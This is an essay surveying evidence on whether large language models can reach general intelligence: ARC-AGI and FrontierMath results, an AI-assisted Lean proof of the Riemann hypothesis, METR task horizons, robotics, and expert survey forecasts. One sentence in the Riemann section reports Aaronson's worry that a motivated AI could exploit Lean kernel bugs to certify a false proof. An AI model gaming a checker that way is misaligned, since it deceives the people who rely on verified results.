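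Experience alone doesn't make a machine learn quickly, either. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, but it can only drive. Silver and Sutton need a more efficient way of learning as well as more experience to learn from.

### Sutskever and the age of research

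Sutskever made this inefficiency his main point in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He had co-created AlexNet and helped lead OpenAI's bet on scale before founding Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build superintelligent AI. He divided recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.

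Sutskever thought models generalise far worse than people, which would explain why they do so well on tests and then make strange mistakes at work. A model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user complains. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect this student to have the better career.

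In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining improved again and its models solved open mathematical problems, which is some evidence against this view. But OpenAI credited long-term research as well as computing power, so a supporter of Sutskever could attribute the gains to the research.

Sutskever also questioned the idea of an AGI that is finished before its release. People know little when they start a job and become useful by learning it. He imagined superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old that developers would release to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. If he is right, a system that can't learn after release lacks one of the most important human abilities, however much it already knows.

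### Why networks forget

Continuing gradient descent after release, the obvious way to let a network keep learning, tends to erase what it has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The simplest rent model from earlier has two weights, a starting price and a price per square metre. If someone fits it to flats in Lyon and then trains it further on flats in Paris, both weights change to fit Paris, and its predictions for Lyon go wrong. A large network has more capacity to fit both cities, but ordinary training on Paris doesn't make it keep its fit to Lyon.

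Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. In one series, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a few of the least-used units. Because this is a fairly small change to the standard method, the result is encouraging for people who want to keep deep networks.

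Others have worked on LLMs directly. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and tested it on older general knowledge. Ordinary training on the new facts reduced its score by 89%. When they updated only the small part of a special memory layer that the model used most for the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a team at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and train on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But the model still forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones. Both experiments used small models and were far shorter than a human career.

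Developers also have ways around the problem. Software can save notes from one session, such as the date a client's tax year ends, and put them in the prompt of the next. This works well for facts but less well for skills, which people often can't put into words. Companies can also train each new model on records of the previous one's work. A supporter of the sufficiency view could say that the series of models is then learning from experience, even if no single model is. But a hospital would still have to wait months for a new model to learn what its current one could have learned in an afternoon if it could keep learning, and the hospital might not let the company have its records.

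Letting each copy learn on the job would solve that problem but make models harder to test before release, because they would keep changing afterward. For example, the assistant a hospital uses in December would differ from the version that passed its tests in June.

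## What have tests, research mathematics and ordinary work shown?

If LLMs lack something that general intelligence requires, they should keep failing at some tasks however much developers improve the models. Sceptics have named such tasks in advance, including puzzles unlike anything in the training data, open problems in mathematics, long pieces of ordinary work, and physical tasks such as driving. Models have since become very good at the puzzles and the mathematics. Their progress with ordinary work is harder to measure, and the results from robots are much less impressive.

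### Puzzles that the model has not seen

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a high score at chess or translation is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of learning them, but the core of it is a ratio:

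generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires beyond what the training examples settle. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and both learn to sort rubbish with 95% accuracy, one from 50 examples and the other from 50,000. A test of skill would rate them equally, but Chollet's measure would rate the first far higher.

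Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that would solve a task, which nobody can calculate in general, so he also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to make the same change to a new grid. In one task, the grids have green lines on a black background, and the change is to colour the areas enclosed by the lines yellow. Most people see the rule quickly. The tasks require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. The testers keep the tasks for official scores secret.

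| Test | Released | People | Early model score | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 64% on average (public evaluation tasks) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 60% on average | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | Above 90% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Able to finish every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

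In June 2024, when the best LLMs still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs mostly apply patterns they have memorised, and called them an off-ramp on the road to AGI. Six months later an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the test, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation. Chollet accepted that o3 really could adapt to new tasks, which no earlier GPT model had been able to do. But he suspected that it did so by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which he saw as a new idea that scaling alone would not have produced. OpenAI's researchers described o3 as an LLM with more reinforcement learning. Chollet's account supports the component view, and OpenAI's supports the sufficiency view.

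ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks that often combine several rules. At least two people solved each task within two attempts, whereas o3 scored only 3.0%. Within about a year, models' scores had risen enough to show that this wasn't a permanent limit. It is less clear that the models became more intelligent in Chollet's sense. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public training puzzles from the first test, and a developer can generate thousands more like them. Such practice adds to the experience in Chollet's formula, so the same score indicates less intelligence. Practice can't supply the answers, though, because each secret task has its own rule.

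ARC-AGI-3 uses small games instead of pairs of grids. The player has to discover the goal and the effect of each action by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the system takes compared with people.

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let OpenAI use its own way of managing what the model keeps in view. This makes a large difference in a long game, because a model that learns on the fifth move that blue keys open blue doors may have to learn it again on the fortieth if it has lost its earlier reasoning.

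People who prefer the higher score can say that human players also remember what they were thinking. Sceptics can answer that OpenAI designed the memory system, so the model didn't solve the games by itself. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare models, which seems right, but the 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do as a finished product. The dispute matters less than it did in September, because by November the best score with the same minimal software had risen to 81.2%.

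Neither score measures the inefficiency LeCun complains about. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in the game, but not the trillions of tokens it was trained on beforehand. A model can therefore learn a game as fast as a person even if it needed far more prior experience to be able to learn that fast.

After o3's success, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is a better guide to his position than his remarks from 2024, which press reports were still repeating in October 2026. Models took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about a year on ARC-AGI-2 and, if one counts the adapter, six months on ARC-AGI-3. By Chollet's standard this is progress towards AGI, since such tasks are getting harder to find, though the ARC-AGI-3 games are still much simpler than most of life.

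### From test problems to open problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Models solved less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the hardest problems to resist AI for at least several years. Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

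FrontierMath results are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. The person who wrote each problem also knew the answer, so the methods needed to solve it already existed. Solving open problems is better evidence, because no solution can have been in the training data.

LLMs began solving open problems in mathematics in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and several independent mathematicians have verified the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In October OpenAI released 706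 significant results at once.

In September OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's proof established that for fluids under a smooth outside force, they sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this. The allegation doesn't cast doubt on the proof, which OpenAI says a computer has checked, but if it is true, people supplied more of the direction than the announcement suggested.

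### What has been checked in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, the expected number of primes below one million would be about 78,627. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as a claim about the Riemann zeta function, namely that every complex number at which the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of exactly 1/2.

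AI had proved a weaker statement before Alpöge's announcement. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this "quasi-Riemann" result puts the real parts of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros within 3/8 of 1/2, and that it already has most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked that proof.

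On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He didn't publish an ordinary paper, because the machine-written draft was unreadable and more than 250,000 pages long. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this checking is an older, completely literal kind of computing, unlike the statistical methods inside Claude.

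The proof had to be valid and had to prove the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the next day. The statement comes from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean, so experts had already vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independently written proof-checking programs accepted the proof.

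*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the code consists of 175,187 modules and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves a generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Anthropic's own programming assistant, so it matters that someone else has repeated them.

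Aaronson's main reservation was about Lean. Past bugs in its kernel had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false. He still bet that the proof would stand, because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed. The certification the next day partly answered his concern, since an error would now have to get past several different checkers. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

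Nobody has yet checked the proof by reading and understanding it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft that explains the methods. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Before the institute considers a prize, its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz, which should make it easier to study.

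### How much people contributed

Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which gave a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a toy version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. A long chain of transformations called theta lifts could then replace the calculus technique. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and from then on did most of the technical work.

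Alpöge admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics, and that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". Mowshowitz points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline in Alpöge's note begins with an OpenAI result of 6 October and ends on 16 November. So the proof also drew on another company's AI. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and Claude compiled the timeline for him, so nobody independent has confirmed who did what.

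The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. The comparison credits Alpöge with choosing the direction, but a jockey usually understands what the horse is doing. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released his own draft proof on the same day after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad considers the draft credible, though Masullo says it is far from ready for publication. If Masullo's proof holds up, a person could solve the problem without AI, but Claude and Alpöge needed only about six weeks.

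### What the mathematics says about general intelligence

Almost nobody expected this result in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected a proof in about 2035, and that five weeks before the announcement Tao said a proof needed "something beyond current AI" and might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually well in the past, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. Anthropic was also too cautious. In August Claude improved a bound on a related question about the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, and the company said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It may still be right about those techniques, but a different approach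 worked three months later.

Supporters of the sufficiency view can reasonably take this as strong evidence that training on tasks with checkable answers extends a model's reasoning well beyond what people have done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI's dangers, thinks the methods should generalise to anything one can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI considers the possibility that such skill doesn't generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model that can solve the hardest mathematical problems might then still struggle to plan a wedding. Even a deep proof can't show which of these is right, because the difficulty in planning a wedding is that no program can check the plan.

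A supporter of the component view could point to Lean, a symbolic system that people designed. Nobody would trust Claude's 17 million lines without it, so the result looks a bit like the hybrids that Marcus recommends. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the idea of using theta lifts didn't come from Lean. The argument would be stronger if Claude turned out to have relied heavily on Lean during its search too.

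The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that there is no proof at all, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know that a statement is true, and Tao has called for his field to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on explaining it. But this is a reason to say that the mathematicians' work is unfinished, and it does little to show that Claude's contribution took no intelligence. The objection also doesn't apply to the quasi-Riemann proof, which experts have already explained.

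### How long a task can a model finish?

Most people don't prove theorems for a living. To measure progress on tasks closer to ordinary work, the research organisation METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, which took them from a few seconds to many hours, and then gave the same tasks to models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

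P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour and a β of about 1. The formula gives it an 80% chance on a task of 15 minutes and a 20% chance on one of four hours.

Horizons have since grown very fast. METR estimated an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model. METR says it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so its chart no longer gives a clear picture of the best models.

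A model with a four-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in four hours. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. In a 2025 study of 18 tasks from real software projects, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but that none of its work was good enough to use without changes. For example, it left out documentation or wrote code that the project's maintainers would have rejected. METR also bases its human times on people who are new to the particular task. Someone who knows a piece of software well can be up to ten times faster, so a four-hour task on METR's scale might take them as little as 24 minutes.

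In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is much larger than that. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at tasks their own staff give them. He calculates that the models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's chart are roughly six hours for Google's models and nine hours for OpenAI's, which is 41 and 33 times as long. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

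These are probably the best public data on the question, because they cover work that people wanted done. They fit Narayanan's argument that reliability improves more slowly than ability. But Naam accepts that up to a tenfold difference in the comparison could come from experts being faster than METR's test-takers, which would leave only a factor of three or four to explain.

The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. If such failures spoil 15% of all tasks for a model that otherwise performs like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model must succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. According to the formula, it can do this only when tasks take less than four minutes. The failures therefore cut its 80% horizon by a factor of four, but reduce its 50% horizon only from 60 minutes to 42. Naam has already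 raised OpenAI's figure to allow for problems like these, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. Still, a low 80% horizon can result from frequent failures of this kind as well as from an inability to do long tasks.

The slow growth since June is harder to explain away than the size of the gap, and it matters more for forecasts. A 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months if real-world horizons doubled every four months, but it could last for decades if they barely grow. However, four months of data is not much, and the tasks may have changed in that time, because staff who find that a model handles simple requests well will tend to give it vaguer ones that take just as long. METR's own study of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up the company's research, which also suggests that models can be very useful without being reliable on long tasks.

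Automatic checking helps explain how models can contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that they fail at one in five 15-minute office tasks. A mathematician using Lean can let a model fail many times, because the program recognises a correct step. If each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts will almost certainly be enough, since the chance that all of them fail is under 1%. A manager who asks for a summary of a supplier's complaints has no program that can recognise a correct summary. If 99 of 100 drafts are wrong, somebody has to read them to find the correct one, and it would be quicker to write the summary without AI.

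### Robots

LeCun's favourite examples of what AI can't do are physical. He has often said that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without practice, and that no robot can. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly observed in 1988 that computers could play draughts as well as an adult long before they could see or move as well as a one-year-old. A common explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while mathematical ability had very little time to evolve, so the skills that feel easiest to people are the most complicated.

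Some experiments suggest that the methods behind LLMs can work for robots too. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to control a wheeled robot with two arms. In jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, the robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, for example by putting dishes in a sink. Only about 400 hours of the model's training data showed mobile robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including different robots and pictures and text from the internet. This is evidence of transfer, which the sufficiency view depends on. But the robot still made mistakes, such as failing to open drawers with unfamiliar handles.

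In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition held the same year, entrants had to get a simulated robot to do 50 household tasks, and received 10,000 demonstrations to train it with. The winning entry scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robots may have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of what the best ones can do now. But it shows that LeCun's examples were still fair in 2025, when LLMs were already winning gold medals in mathematics.

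The evidence from driving is more mixed. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in several cities, but they needed far more practice than a teenager needs to learn to drive.

The disagreement is over whether robots need more data or a better way of learning. No source of data on hand movements is comparable to the internet. Someone who expects scaling to be enough can argue that this shortage is temporary. A fleet of 1,000 robots would collect 400 hours of experience in 24 minutes, though so far a person has often had to steer the robot to produce useful data. LeCun would answer that a child can learn without a fleet's worth of data. Both could be right, in which case current methods would eventually produce a capable household robot, but at a much higher cost than a method that learned as children do.

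### What uneven ability means for the three views

An average score would hide how uneven these abilities are and depend heavily on which tasks were chosen. The best models of late 2026 would look more capable than nearly any human if the tasks were proofs, programs and exam questions, but unreliable if they were housework, long projects and unclear requests. People use their intelligence for both kinds of task.

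The sufficiency view doesn't require every ability to arrive at the same time. Its supporters should expect models to improve first where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, and that is largely what has happened. The view's main difficulty is that most of the remaining tasks lack plentiful data, easy checking or both. The best evidence in its favour would be a steep rise in the workplace horizons that OpenAI and Google measure, or robots that get much better without much more robot data, and the Riemann proof can't substitute for either.

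The component view also predicts uneven ability, and the weak areas are roughly the ones that LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever named. But missing data can cause a gap just as a missing component can. People should be cautious about inferring a permanent limit from a low score, since models went from 3.0% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 without anyone building in Marcus's symbolic rules or LeCun's world model. Someone who regards o3's way of reasoning as a new component, as Chollet did, can argue that the component view has already been right once.

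How people used the models gives the tool view some support. Alpöge chose the problem and the direction, and employees at OpenAI and Google still decide which tasks to delegate and whether the results are good. It makes sense for a firm to treat a system as a tool if it excels at some things and fails unpredictably at others. But the test and research results make it even harder to maintain that these models are tools for particular tasks. Jordan's argument about designing the systems around a model doesn't depend on that claim, and none of these tests measured how well those systems are designed.

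## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Test results leave much to judgement, so several groups have surveyed researchers. The surveys cover two questions: whether current methods are enough for general intelligence, and when it will arrive. Answers to one question are a poor guide to answers to the other. A researcher who thinks that LLMs are a dead end may still expect general intelligence within ten years, because somebody might find the missing idea by then. Another may think that current methods are enough in principle but that building the data centres will take 50 years.

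### Are current methods enough?

The best-known result comes from a survey that AAAI ran alongside its panel's March 2025 report. According to the report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described this as a verdict on scaling up LLMs. The survey's wording is broader, since current approaches also include reinforcement learning, robots that learn by practice and hybrids with symbolic programs. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the sufficiency view than the headline suggests.

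But respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, as the first reasoning models were coming out, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Two respondents who expected the same future could have answered differently if one saw training on checkable answers as part of the current approach and the other saw it as a new idea.

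AAAI heard from only 475 people, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% those for the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 76% represents the views of about 150 to 260 people. Random error in a group that size is only five to seven percentage points, too little to turn 76% into a minority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer. The panel warned about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

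AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said at least 75%, and the other 38.2% said 25% or less. It is hard to say what 50% of a system's techniques would be, so these answers may support Marcus's hybrids less strongly than they appear to. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an LLM found the argument and a symbolic program checked it. That system could be called half symbolic based on its components, even though its computation was probably almost entirely neural. Most respondents seem to have seen symbolic methods as a useful ingredient of reasoning rather than its definition, since only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning.

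An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language technology, about a more modest goal. Julian Michael and colleagues conducted it in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Yet 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. A supporter of the component view could accept the second claim and reject the first.

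Michael and colleagues also asked people to guess how their peers would answer. The typical guess was that 47% would agree with the claim about scaling, but only 17% did. Surveys are worth running because even people inside a field can badly misjudge what their peers believe. The main results come from 327 people who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of everyone who qualified, so the 17% may not be exact, but only a very unusual sample would produce it if the true figure were close to 47%.

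In the most recent and smallest survey, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people between 1 and 9 October 2026. All of them had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be. There is little reason to assume that the sample was random, and even if it was, the margin of error on the first figure would be nearly ten percentage points.

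The AAAI and Cybernews figures can't show whether opinion shifted between early 2025 and late 2026, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. AAAI asked how likely scaling was to succeed, while Cybernews offered the answer "might be sufficient", which someone could choose even if they thought success unlikely. Confident supporters of the sufficiency view were a minority in every survey. This was still true in October 2026, after OpenAI's models had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems but before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof.

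### Expecting a breakthrough soon

Cybernews asked the same people when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it was impossible.

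These percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years, and 54 who thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since there were 103 respondents, at least 19 (68 + 54 − 103) held both opinions. They may think the breakthrough is close, perhaps because so many people are looking for it or because AI systems can help with the search.

The survey also included 23 people who said AGI already exists, but only 20 who said current methods are sufficient to build it. At least three people therefore thought AGI existed but didn't say current methods were sufficient. They might have taken "current methods" to mean LLMs alone, or not compared their two answers. Three people in an online survey don't matter much, but answers to such questions are clearly less considered than percentages with a decimal point make them look.

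### Four rounds of the same questions

The longest series of date forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has asked almost identical questions in four rounds since 2016. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table lists the dates by which each has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

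| Round | Responses | Response rate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organisation wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses, after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), whereas AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 2060. DailyAI reported that the forecast for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a larger shift than for HLMI.

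In the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. From 2023 it invited authors from six venues. The response rate has fallen, and Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says that a rate of around 10% is to be expected with more than 20,000 invitations, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

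Grace was mostly answering the suspicion that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. Her best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is convincing evidence about the risk estimates, but it doesn't directly test for bias in the dates. AI Impacts did find one such bias. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as others to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

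Another bias may work in the same direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to in the venues that AI Impacts draws on, so the survey probably includes too few of them, as Portfolio reports. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. It did not compare the staff with academic researchers, and not everyone at Anthropic does research. But if people at other AI companies have similar expectations, including more of them would make the combined date earlier.

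Researchers' forecast for HLMI moved from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024, although only eight years had passed. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Forecasters who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise their forecast next, because if they could, they would revise it now. Three revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers had been too slow to react. This is weak evidence, though, because the first revision was tiny, and if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would be towards earlier dates one time in eight.

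The trend looks less impressive over a longer period. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, about the same date as in 2024. Müller and Bostrom questioned different groups of people and used an easier target, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Because the later target is harder, the same date still implies faster progress, but the speedup is much smaller than the change since 2016 suggests.

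### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts calculates the HLMI dates by combining answers to two versions of a question, so the dates are not simply what the median researcher expects, though they are often described that way. It randomly gives each respondent one version. In one, people give the probability that HLMI will exist by each of three dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. In the other, they give the years by which the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. People tend to give later forecasts when asked for probabilities, even though both versions cover the same information.

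Each person's answers give only three points, so AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them to estimate that person's probability for every year. In 2023 it fitted 1,714 of these curves, averaged them for each year, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Suppose three researchers have even odds of HLMI in 5, 20 and 100 years. The simplest kind of gamma curve gives a researcher whose 50% date is m years away the following probability that HLMI will exist within t years:

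P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

After 18 years the three researchers' probabilities are 92%, 46% and 12%, which average 50%. The group's 50% date is therefore 18 years away, close to the middle researcher's 20. The average reaches 80% only after about 86 years. The first two researchers are almost certain that HLMI will exist by then, so the 80% date depends almost entirely on the sceptic.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 results and gave dates for several probabilities.

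| Probability | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 2103 |

The year 2843 is not a credible forecast, because it mostly comes from extending the curves of very sceptical respondents centuries beyond the dates the survey asked about. The combined column also shows how much the analyst's choices matter. It reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the other two columns. A plain average of two curves can never do that, so the combined curve must also reflect different decisions about how to fit or merge the answers. Adamczewski's choices are not obviously worse than those of AI Impacts, yet they give a 50% date 26 years later than the usual HLMI figure.

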